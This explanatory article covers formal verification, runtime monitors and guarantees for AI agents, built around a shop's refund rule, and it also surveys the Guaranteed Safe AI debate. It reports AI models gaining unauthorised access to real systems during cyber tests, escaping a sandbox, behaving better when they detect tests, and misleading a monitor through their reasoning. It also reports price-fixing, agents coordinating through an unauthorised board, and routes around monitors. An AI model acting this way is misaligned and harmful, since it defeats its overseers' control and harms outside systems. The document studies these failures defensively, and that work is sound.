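Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure can greatly change what a clean test record shows. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps that an agent must complete in order. Testers start the agent ten times at each step, and it fails every time. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the testers can say with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, they can say this for only ten attempts.

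Safeguards can also fail together. If two checks each miss 1% of violations independently, both miss the same violation 0.01% of the time. But *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that when the same language model performs both checks, one weakness can make both fail. The combined miss rate could then be as high as 1%.

Some methods avoid the independence assumption. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a classifier estimates a 45% chance that one message contains secrets and a 25% chance that another does. A monitor that tested each message against a 50% threshold would let the agent send both to an outside service. The chance that at least one contains secrets is 59% if the two are independent, and could be up to 70% if they are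 not. The paper's method computes an upper bound on this chance that holds whatever the correlation, and blocks the action if the bound is above the threshold. The bound is sound only if the probabilities supplied to the monitor are correct.

### Model updates and new users

A model update breaks the assumption that the tested agent and the deployed agent are the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT, hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 cases per 100,000 responses, while help with non-violent wrongdoing fell from 31.0 to 23.6. Engineers therefore can't assume that a bound or Markov chain from the old model holds for the new one. They can fix this by testing again, and may need to add states to the chain if the updated agent behaves in new ways.

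Rates also change without a new model. For the typical category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes in the system's instructions or in what users ask may explain part of this.

One way to predict a new model's failure rates before release is to take real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next response. For GPT-5.4, this method was no more accurate overall than assuming that the old rates would stay the same, although it was more accurate for most categories that changed substantially. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences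 between the test software and the real system, not from changes in users' conversations.

Ordinary tests may be even less representative. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even many clean runs could give a bound that is too low.

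### Attackers

A failure rate is an average over requests. An agent with a rate of 0.1% might have a small chance of failing on each request, or it might always fail on one particular wording that appears once in 1,000 requests. An attacker who finds that wording can make the agent fail every time.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these worst cases. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce harmful output, then extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts to a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. However, the method assumes that deployed prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt after a failed attempt.

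A determined attacker can break all the assumptions about the agent's surroundings at once. Choosing unusual requests changes the mix of inputs, and learning from each failure makes later attempts depend on earlier ones. An instruction planted in an email can make the "working" state far more dangerous than estimated from the traces, if the chain has no state for having read the instruction. The bound of Solko-Breslin and colleagues allows for correlated errors, but it holds only if attackers can't change the tools' measured failure rates. By contrast, a deterministic monitor that correctly blocks a forbidden tool call will block the same call on every retry.

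## Do the formal rules say what people meant?

A monitor, a solver or a proof can guarantee only that an agent follows the specification someone wrote. If that specification is wrong, the monitor still enforces it, and the shop's records show 100% conformance. The shop then trusts its agent more than it would without a check, but is no better protected. Dantas and colleagues call this the false-assurance problem and regard specification as the bottleneck for the whole field.

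### Two refunds of $300

Suppose the shop's manager writes, "Refunds above $500 need approval." A natural translation is

G(refund(o, v) ∧ v > 500 ⇒ approved(o, v))

where o is the order, v is the amount, and approved(o, v) is true if a manager has approved that refund. A monitor can enforce this exactly, and a solver can prove that no single refund above $500 goes out without approval.

If a customer returns a $600 order in two parcels and the agent issues a $300 refund for each, neither call triggers the rule. The shop refunds $600 without approval, and the trace contains no violation. This can happen without any cheating, for example when the customer posts the parcels on different days.

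The obvious repair is a running total. If paid(o) is the amount already refunded on order o, the rule becomes

G(refund(o, v) ∧ paid(o) + v > 500 ⇒ approved(o, v))

The first refund still passes, but the second brings the total to $600 and needs approval.

This version has gaps too. A customer with two orders can get $300 back on each without approval. Counting refunds by customer instead of by order fixes that, but the total then never falls, so someone who has had $490 refunded over five years needs a manager's approval for a $15 refund. Counting only the last 30 days fixes that too, but lets a customer collect $500 on day 1 and another $500 on day 31. The rule also covers only refunds, while the agent may be able to give store credit or send a free replacement, which can cost the shop just as much. And once a manager has approved $600 on an order, the formula requires new approval for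 every further refund, even one of $5.

A solver would not report an error in any of these versions, because each is consistent and enforceable. Choosing between them means deciding how to treat customers, and the manager's sentence doesn't determine that choice.

### Rules that never apply

In logic, "A ⇒ B" is true whenever A is false, so a rule whose trigger never occurs holds "vacuously" in every trace. The retail agent in τ-bench issues refunds through a tool called `return_delivered_order_items`, so a rule about a tool called `refund` would never apply to it. The same thing happens if the rule's author writes a $500 threshold as 50,000, thinking in cents, but the tool reports dollars. In both cases, the monitor never blocks a refund, and a model checker reports that the rule holds.

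Engineers can test for this by replacing the rule's requirement with "false":

G(refund(o, v) ∧ v > 500 ⇒ false)

This formula means that no refund above $500 ever takes place. If it also passes the model checker, the approval condition in the original rule had no effect on the result. For a rule set, the engineer can use a solver to look for any permitted request that meets the trigger.

A rule set can also satisfy every safety property by being so strict that it permits nothing. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) examined 587 sets of access rules for AWS's cloud, most of them altered versions of 41 originals, and found that 41 of the 587 sets (7%) allowed no requests.

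It is harder to notice a rule that applies often but not in the cases that matter. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked six language models to translate a requirement that a system allow manual override except during two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. A typical answer, from GPT-5 mini, was

G((auto ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) ⇒ X override)

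where "auto" means that automatic control is active. This formula requires the system to permit override at the next step when neither condition holds. When one of them does hold, the left side is false and the formula is satisfied whether or not the system permits override. The prohibition, which was the point of the requirement, is missing. It would need a rule such as

G((EMCON ∨ HERO) ⇒ ¬override)

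Only 17% of the models' translations of this requirement were correct, the worst result among the 15 requirements in the test.

### How accurately do language models translate rules?

Few shop managers can write temporal logic, so a language model will often do it for them. The best-known evidence on such translation comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models could translate English descriptions of simple planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, into PDDL, a formal language for planning. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Most of the wrong answers would have led a planner to produce a valid plan for something the user had not asked for. The best model tested, a version of Gemma 2 27B trained on the task, got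 34.2% right.

Dantas and colleagues still rely on these two figures, but the figures come from 2024 models and partly reflect a quirk of the test. The models kept adding object types that these versions of the problems did not use, and GPT-4o's score rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these additions.

Current models do much better. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, tested two of them on instructions for robots and on sentences with nested temporal conditions. A translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula. The two large models had one run each:

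| Translator | Instructions naming new places and objects | Nested conditions of unfamiliar form | Commands for a mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Small specialised translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The small translator that Schön and colleagues built to run on a robot picks answers from fixed lists instead of generating text, and software assembles those answers into a formula. Every formula it produces is therefore well formed, but that is little evidence that the formula means what was intended. On the first benchmark, the translator could express 99.4% of the intended formulas but produced the right one only 80% of the time.

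Even 97% may not be enough for a whole rule set. If a shop has 30 rules and each translation is independently correct with probability 0.972, the chance that all 30 are correct is

0.972³⁰ ≈ 0.43

In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, GPT-5.2 was right on its first attempt 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. Accuracy also varies with the kind of sentence. All six models correctly translated a long requirement to retry a failed call until one of several things happened, because its wording follows the structure of the logic. They were right only 27% of the time on a requirement that only the person who started a call can speak and everyone else can only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. Rules for agents are often of this kind, since they concern who may do what and with which exceptions.

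These scores also assume that each sentence has one correct translation. One of Schön and colleagues' examples tells a robot at street 5 to keep out of parking lot 2 "until you reach house 4", which they translate as

G(street_5 ⇒ (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4))

The operator U requires the robot to reach house 4 eventually. Someone who only wanted to keep the robot out of the car park might not have meant to require this, and would need the weaker operator W, which allows the robot never to arrive. A monitor can fully enforce only the version with W, because only that version is a safety property.

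Ambiguity of this sort is common. For *NeuroSTAR* (2026), researchers removed 48.43% of the data in existing translation benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Their system, which compares several candidate formulas and refines them until they converge, then scored 96.4% and 100% on the two most strictly filtered datasets. A company can't discard its ambiguous rules, so it should expect lower accuracy or a lot of questions about what the rules mean. When the same researchers turned to driving law, the main obstacle was that the formal language lacked terms for facts the law mentions.

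### Tests that a wrong translation can pass

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's written rules into specifications for Agent-C, then compared their effect on an agent with that of hand-written specifications. The generated specifications differed mostly by adding checks. With either set, an agent using Qwen3-8B achieved 100% conformance and 42.11% utility on ordinary retail tasks.

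This result is encouraging for anyone who can't write such rules, but the test used one small agent and cooperative customers. Two rule sets can differ in cases that these customers never create, like a refund split across two orders. The 17 adversarial retail tasks would have been a harder test. A solver could also have searched for a trace that one rule set accepts and the other rejects.

The same problem affects any evaluation that looks only at final verdicts. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a monitor with a machine-checked proof, cites other work on detecting wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. For example, the faulty per-refund rule and the running-total rule both block an unapproved refund of $600 and allow one of $50, so a test with only those two cases would pass either rule.

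Amazon sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that depends on such translation to compare a chatbot's answers with a company's rules. *VERAFI* (2025) describes how a language model turns a plain-language document into structured rules, each with a formula for an SMT solver and an English version. The service must also translate each answer into logic before the solver can check it. When AWS made the checks generally available in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". That figure is a best case for verdicts on answers, and it does not measure how likely a particular shop's formal refund rule is to match what the manager meant.

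### Finding the mistake before a customer does

One remedy is to show people how the software translated their sentence. Newcomb and Ochoa describe NL2Spec, a 2023 tool in which a language model links each phrase to a piece of the formula, so the user can correct one piece without rewriting the rest. This works only if the user notices what is missing. For the refund rule, the user would have to see "refunds" linked to the tool for returning delivered items and remember that cancelling a paid order also returns money.

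Software can help by working out which question to ask. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this idea to medical devices. A language model formalises the same requirement several times, and differences between the results expose ambiguity. Suppose one translation of the refund rule adds up refunds by order and another by customer. A solver can find a case where they give different results, such as a customer who gets $300 back on each of two orders. The manager can then answer "Should the second refund need approval?" without reading any logic. However, this method misses any mistake that every translation shares, and Newcomb and Ochoa saw the same misuse of implication across models in the override example.

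A fluent English explanation of a formal rule is poor evidence that the rule is right. Vatsa and colleagues had models explain access rules and then, in a fresh session, rebuild the rules from the explanation alone. For the reasoning models, explanations of the original and rebuilt rules were 91% to 96% similar. But depending on the model, 36% to 94% of the rebuilt rule sets allowed exactly the same requests as the originals. The same models correctly predicted whether a rule set would allow a given request just 59% to 68% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate.

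It is safer to compute what the rules allow and show people the result. Vatsa and colleagues' tool builds an automaton that accepts exactly the permitted requests and extracts a text pattern from it. A language model then simplifies the pattern, and the tool measures how closely the simpler version matches the exact one. If the match falls below a threshold the user sets, the tool shows the exact version instead. In one example, a musician wants to publish some songs and lyrics. The rules are hard to follow because they first allow everything and then deny everything except two groups of files. The pattern lists only those two groups.

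They tested the tool with 41 graduate students and software engineers, who answered questions about access rules first from the raw text and then with the tool:

| Task | Correct from raw rules | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the rules allow | 61.0% | 100% |
| Name one exposed location that should be private | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| Say what access a rewrite added | 43.9% | 95.1% |
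| Say what access a rewrite removed | 39.0% | 92.7% |

Most people who read the raw text thought the rewrite had changed something, but it had not. Everyone used the tool second, so practice may explain part of the gain. The improvement on the second task could be due to chance, but the other improvements are large enough that practice alone is unlikely to explain them. The study covered only two scenarios, and its rules had no temporal conditions.

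Counterexamples serve a similar purpose by showing one concrete case instead of the whole set. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* reports that they were the strongest signal for repairing answers to questions about requirements. The repair was automatic, so this result doesn't show how well people use counterexamples. There is little evidence on ordinary users. A 12-participant study of VeriPlan, a 2025 planning tool that translates users' rules and checks a language model's plans against them, reported improvements in perceived quality, usability and satisfaction. These measure what people thought of the tool, and people can be satisfied with a rule that doesn't express what they meant.

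A company that already runs an agent can also replay old traces against a draft rule, as AWS's Greenlight does before a team accepts a change. If the running-total rule would have stopped 40 of last month's refunds, the manager can read those 40 cases and decide whether they needed approval. Replay also shows whether a rule's trigger ever occurred. It is better at finding false blocks than gaps, because nobody looks at the calls a draft allows unless they were already marked as bad. If no customer has yet split a refund, replay will not show that the first version of the rule allows it. Pogorelec reports that Greenlight can also use an agent's recent activity to propose updates for people to review, which could catch new problems, but only after they have happened.

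### Why a proof cannot settle the question

A proof relates one formal statement to another. It can show that the monitor's code implements the refund rule, or that the rule implies some broader requirement. It can't show that the rule matches what the manager meant, because that isn't a formal statement and depends on the manager's purposes, the shop's habits and cases nobody has considered yet.

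Someone could write the intention as a formula I and prove that the rule set implies I. The proof would be useful because I might be shorter than the rule set. But the manager would still have to check whether I is right, and adding another formula would raise the same question. At some point a person has to judge whether a formal statement matches an informal purpose.

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents turn a developer's intention into a formal statement and translate the program into a language with a built-in verifier, which checks every proof. Nobody has formally established that all the translations are correct, so the paper calls the process "formal program reasoning" and says that users should not take it for end-to-end verification. Users can review the translated statements, point out errors and have the software try again.

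Vatsa and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion, which they call the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox. If an administrator can give a complete and unambiguous specification, existing tools can compile it without a language model. If the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing definite to check the model's interpretation against. This conclusion seems too strong, because people can often recognise a wrong result without being able to write the right rule in advance. The manager who wrote "refunds above $500 need approval" never mentioned split refunds, but would probably object to a $600 refund made as two payments of $300. Vatsa and colleagues' own user study suggests that people can judge rules well when they can see what the rules allow.

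An explicit rule therefore has an advantage over an instruction such as "use good judgement about large refunds", because the manager can read the rule, try it on difficult cases and correct it. The monitor will then apply the correction to every later call. With the vaguer instruction, the shop would have to infer the agent's threshold from its behaviour, and the threshold might change with the next model.

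That advantage shrinks as the rules get longer. Most participants in the user study misread a change in raw access rules, and each exception the shop adds to its refund rule makes a similar mistake more likely. The shop might do better with a blunt rule, such as requiring approval for any single refund above $500 or any second refund to the same customer within 30 days. This would delay some harmless refunds, but the manager could check the rule without help.

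## Why can an agent that obeys verified rules still do harm?

Suppose the shop has settled on the right refund rule, and an engineer has proved that the monitor enforces it. The guarantee is still conditional:

M ∧ E ∧ O ∧ B ⇒ P

M means that every action passes through the monitor, E that the environment matches its model, O that the monitor's observations are accurate, and B that the trusted base works. P is the safety property, such as "no order gets more than $500 back without approval". The proof shows that P holds if all four conditions hold, but it doesn't show that they do. Engineers have to support the conditions by inspection, testing or further proofs, which have their own assumptions. If any condition is false, the theorem is still true, but the shop can't conclude anything from it about its refunds.

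P can fail only if at least one condition fails, so

Pr(¬P) ≤ Pr(¬M) + Pr(¬E) + Pr(¬O) + Pr(¬B)

This holds even if the conditions tend to fail together. If three of them each fail in one run in a million and the fourth fails in one run in 100, the bound is about 1%, and improving the first three would barely lower it.

### Routes around the monitor

Moon and Varshney proved their theorem for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They assume condition M, which they call "effect exclusivity", meaning that every effect the agent can have on the outside world goes through the verified interface and appears in the model as an event. The theorem does not cover effects that take another route.

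The retail agent could also issue a refund without calling the refund tool if it could run commands on a machine that stored the database password. The monitor would then never evaluate the refund rule.

Real test environments have had similar faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a review of the company's recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside its sandbox software, the review found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had used various configuration errors, but none of these led to the compromise of a system outside the sandbox. A proof about the sandbox's code could easily miss such errors, because they are in its settings.

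A shop can make bypassing the monitor less useful by keeping passwords away from the agent, as OpenShell does. A request that avoids the monitor then reaches the database without the password it needs.

### A false assumption about the network

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Each test gave a Claude model a fictional target, and the prompt stated that the model had no internet access. In all four, a configuration error had left the internet reachable, and the models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Nobody had formally verified these tests, but a proof that assumed a sealed network would not have applied, because the error made that assumption false.

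Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and the outside partner that built the tests. Neither noticed it until a review in July, although the earliest of the four incidents happened in January.

Engineers could have checked the network beforehand. Let R be the set of machines that belong to the exercise, and let a be the service through which the test software runs the model. The property is that, for every destination d,

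reachable(d) ⇒ d ∈ R ∪ {a}

A solver can check this against the network's routing and firewall rules. Engineers can then try to connect from inside, in case the real network differs from its written configuration. The check has to follow chains of connections, because the models reached some of the machines with internet access during the exercise. Anthropic says that validating every internet path in advance would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and it now asks its partners to verify the configuration before each test.

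No network check can determine whether a system belongs to the exercise and whether the agent has permission to act on it. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, so a rule that allowed the agent to contact only the named company would also have allowed contact with the real one. A rule based on network addresses could have distinguished the two, but someone would first have had to list the right addresses, and none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

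Anthropic's experiments suggest that the models' own judgement was a poor substitute for such a list. Researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the tool results from its incident, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of them came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the run from a point just before a harmful plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time with or without these signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

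Reminders about the task's scope quickly lost their effect. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A monitor that blocks connections outside R applies the same limit at every step.

Newer models do better, but not well enough to replace such a monitor. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the software running the simulation actively tried to provoke misbehaviour.

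In a separate incident, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a check that the network matched its configuration would have passed. Preventing the harm would have required rules about what the agent could do on the internet, or better judgement by the model.

Anthropic now recommends that prompts give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The claim is part of condition E and may be false, for example if somebody has left a connection open. The instruction still applies in that case, and a monitor can enforce it.

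### Evidence that the agent can write

Condition O fails when the monitor receives a false or incomplete account of what happened, for example if Tether misses a copied file. The problem is more serious when the agent itself produces the evidence the monitor relies on, as in Agent-C's test shop, where the agent recorded the customer's consent.

Anthropic found a similar weakness in a language-model monitor that reviews recorded runs. The monitor flagged only about 1% of actions in the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

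Removing the reasoning does not solve the problem in every case. In another incident, the same monitor flagged the run only because the model had described the harm it was causing. The tool calls and their results did not trigger a flag, perhaps because they did not make the harm clear.

A formal monitor cannot be persuaded in this way, because it evaluates recorded facts instead of arguments. But it can still reach the wrong verdict if the agent can write those facts. The shop's engineers should therefore decide which component may record each fact in a rule. For example, if a refund depends on a returned parcel, the warehouse's scanner should record the return, and the agent should be able to read that record but not change it.

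### Flaws beneath the proof

The guarantee from Moon and Varshney's proof depends on the rules being right, the abstract model matching the code, and modelled events corresponding to real effects. It also depends on the Dafny verifier and compiler, the operating system, the hardware, and a small piece of code that passes the AI's chosen actions to the verified software all working correctly. The AI model does not have to be trusted.

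Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that went undiscovered for nearly a decade and let a program gain privileges it should not have had. An agent that exploited such a flaw could change or bypass the monitor without revealing any mistake in the monitor's proof. Verifiers also make simplifying assumptions, such as exact arithmetic, that may not hold on the actual machine.

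In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability in the software that enforced the isolation. Checking the firewall settings could not have revealed this flaw, though it could have revealed the path that was already open in the Anthropic incidents.

Ordinary software can run for years without triggering a rare flaw, but a capable agent may search for one. Its developers therefore cannot estimate the risk from how rarely the flaw has caused trouble. Anthropic now recommends that testers first ask the model to try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. This test can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that none remain.

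Moon and Varshney recommend running verified agent software inside a sandbox. The verified software blocks forbidden actions at the agent's interface, and the sandbox limits the damage from bugs or bypasses below that interface. The sandbox adds less protection if both depend on the same kernel, because one kernel error could disable both.

### Harm through permitted actions

Even if all four conditions hold, P may not rule out the harm that matters. Suppose the retail agent may email any current customer, provided the message contains no secret data:

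G(email(r, m) ⇒ customer(r) ∧ ¬secret(m))

The agent writes to Mei Davis, falsely claiming that the manufacturer has recalled her water bottle because it leaks a toxic chemical, and suggests that she throw it away and buy the steel version. The agent obeys the rule throughout because the recipient is a customer, the message contains no secret, and Mei places the new order herself, so the agent never makes a payment that the monitor could block.

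Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and non-deception from their method because these depend on what the text means. According to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), it is also hard to prove that a chatbot's answer will not misinform anyone, because the answer might appear in a political speech, on social media or in an email to a stranger, and the developer would not know whose mind to model. Even a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people when taken out of context.

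The shop can restrict what the agent writes, for example by letting it choose only among 16 approved messages, with ordinary software filling in recalls, prices and dates from the shop's records. Each choice would then carry at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. The agent could no longer invent a recall, but it might still send a true message at a misleading moment. It would also be less useful to a customer with an unusual question.

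Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes a stricter requirement for highly capable AI systems: a proof that an answer is both correct and unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit, so it can't hide a message in its choice among several correct answers. A reader of the article pointed out that the AI might still convey information through its response time or energy use.

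### Several agents that each obey their rules

Guarantees about separate agents do not automatically combine into a guarantee about the group. If the shop has one agent for refunds and another for goodwill payments, and each may give a customer up to $500, a customer can receive $1,000 without either agent breaking its rule. Checking both agents' payments against a shared running total would prevent this.

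A less obvious problem arises when each agent's guarantee depends on the other's. Suppose a sales agent assumes that a payment agent has checked the customer's identity, and the payment agent assumes that the sales agent has. Let S mean "the sales agent's orders are genuine" and Q mean "the payment agent's charges are genuine". Engineers may have proved both

Q ⇒ S and S ⇒ Q

but both statements are also true when S and Q are false. The proofs support a useful conclusion only if something outside the circle establishes S or Q, such as a login system that checks identity before either agent acts.

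Agents from different companies can also affect each other without sharing any software. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, and each has a rule that its price must stay within 20% of its competitor's. One agent always sets its price 1% below the other shop's, while the other agent adds 20% to the first shop's price. Each round multiplies the price by

0.99 × 1.20 = 1.188

After ten rounds, a $20 kettle costs about $112. Each agent's monitor would correctly report full compliance. A price ceiling would stop the increase, but someone has to anticipate or notice the problem.

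Price-fixing is harder to detect because each price may be acceptable by itself, and the harm comes from an agreement between sellers. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after earlier describing it as unethical. A monitor that checked only whether each price was within a permitted range would not have flagged it.

Dantas and colleagues warn that an agent's actions can be "individually plausible yet collectively catastrophic", and the same is true of separate agents' actions. One company can give all its agents a common monitor and model their interactions, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. When agents belong to different companies, possibly nobody can observe the whole trace. Agents may also communicate in ways their designers did not plan. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,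 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated an attack through an unauthorised message board, though those agents were not obeying their rules.

### How far can proof reach?

Some researchers want to extend formal guarantees well beyond tool calls. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argued that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Omohundro describes a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. The AI must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets a specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and lets only verified actions through.

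Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes extracting an addition algorithm from a trained neural network, translating it into Python, and proving in Dafny that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example but considers it evidence that provably safe AI is achievable. He argues that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling medicines without them is.

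Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general framework with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks the AI's proposed actions against both. The result can be a bound on probability instead of an absolute guarantee. In a simplified form, if 𝒲 is a set of possible world models, the verifier must show that

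Pr_W(harm) ≤ ε for every W in 𝒲

where ε is the acceptable risk. The bound applies to the real world if the real world behaves like at least one model in 𝒲.

Dickson's main objection is that proofs concern symbols, and nobody has a good enough symbolic model of the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 to show that its onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, or that the software would survive a defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. If half of all missions fail, eliminating software failures would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

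Biology is much harder to model. Dickson notes that a leading cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person might require simulating about 36 trillion cells over several years. It would also require data about the person's initial state, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of data.

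Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs against stated properties. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several but argues that its advocates claim too much. One objection is that even a small language model is far too large for verification tools. Another is that if verification relies on a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort directly on identifying threats and deciding whether the defences against them are adequate.

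The talk also casts doubt on replacing agents with tools that only answer questions. A user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and using a short program to carry out each answer.

Ammann replies that the framework does not require proofs about the weights of large AI models or exact predictions of the world. The world model can be a "sound overapproximation", meaning that it allows for everything that might happen, even if it also allows for things that can't. Suppose the warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second squared, depending on the floor. It needs at most 2²/(2 × 1.5) ≈ 1.33 metres to stop, so a controller that always leaves 1.4 metres is safe throughout this range, even if the exact condition of the floor is unknown.

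Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such models can be both sound and informative. If the model must also cover an icy floor, where braking might fall to 0.2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows to 10 metres, and the robot might be unable to move in an ordinary aisle. Covering a narrower range of conditions would let the robot work but might omit one it will meet. Whether a model can be both sound and informative depends partly on the domain. Ammann considers the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on how particular people behave.

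Ammann also proposes monitoring the real system and switching to a more cautious controller if observations depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds agrees with the monitoring but objects that it would be pointless if the original guarantee were as strong as the word suggests. This objection is fair against a claim of absolute safety but weaker against a conditional guarantee, because monitoring can detect when condition E has failed, and the cautious controller can then help if the warning comes early enough.

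The disagreement about DNA synthesis machines shows how much depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro answers that the proposal was never to determine automatically which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list, and the machine would have to satisfy

G(synthesise(s) ⇒ s ∈ Approved)

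This has the same form as a rule that restricts the retail agent's recipients. It is much easier to verify, but the board still has to judge the biology, and researchers cannot synthesise even a harmless new sequence until the board approves it. The machine's hardware must also resist tampering.

Ammann suggests automating part of the judgement. Software would compare every protein a virus can produce with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This would avoid simulating a whole body but also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledges that the wider system built on this idea is beyond current capabilities.

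### What the Safeguarded AI programme has changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this line of research through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led until recently. According to ARIA (2025), the programme dropped a planned phase in which a dedicated team would have developed machine-learning capabilities for the workflow, because its leaders had come to expect that general-purpose frontier models would soon provide many of them. The leaders also thought it more likely than not that they would select no team for the work.

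Dickson argued that AI would help with proofs but wouldn't help with modelling and specification until it was too late. AI systems now write large software proofs, but the modelling problem remains. ARIA responded by expanding its work on the programme's modelling tools and then moved towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Success would show that proofs can cover widely used systems, but Dickson already considered formal verification useful for these systems, so the argument about biology or human behaviour would remain unsettled.

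ARIA still hopes that organisations will eventually use AI with quantitative safety assurances to balance electricity grids, manage supply chains and design clinical trials. A controller that ran a real grid within a proven and usefully small limit on risk would be better evidence for the framework than another software proof. Hatfield-Dodds has asked for a demonstration project, but ARIA's programme has not yet funded one.

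### Which objections apply to tool calls?

Several of these objections barely apply to a refund monitor. The size of the language model does not matter, because the proof allows for any proposal the model might make. The monitor can add up refunds without simulating a customer's body or mind, and engineers can build it with existing tools. It is also designed for an AI that acts as an agent, so it does not depend on keeping AI systems as passive tools.

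Dickson's distinction between symbols and the world applies whenever a rule refers to something physical. The refund is an entry in a computer system, but the customer's return of the kettle is a physical event. A scanner may record that the parcel arrived when the box contains a brick. The monitor would then be correct to approve the refund based on the records, but the shop would not get its kettle back.

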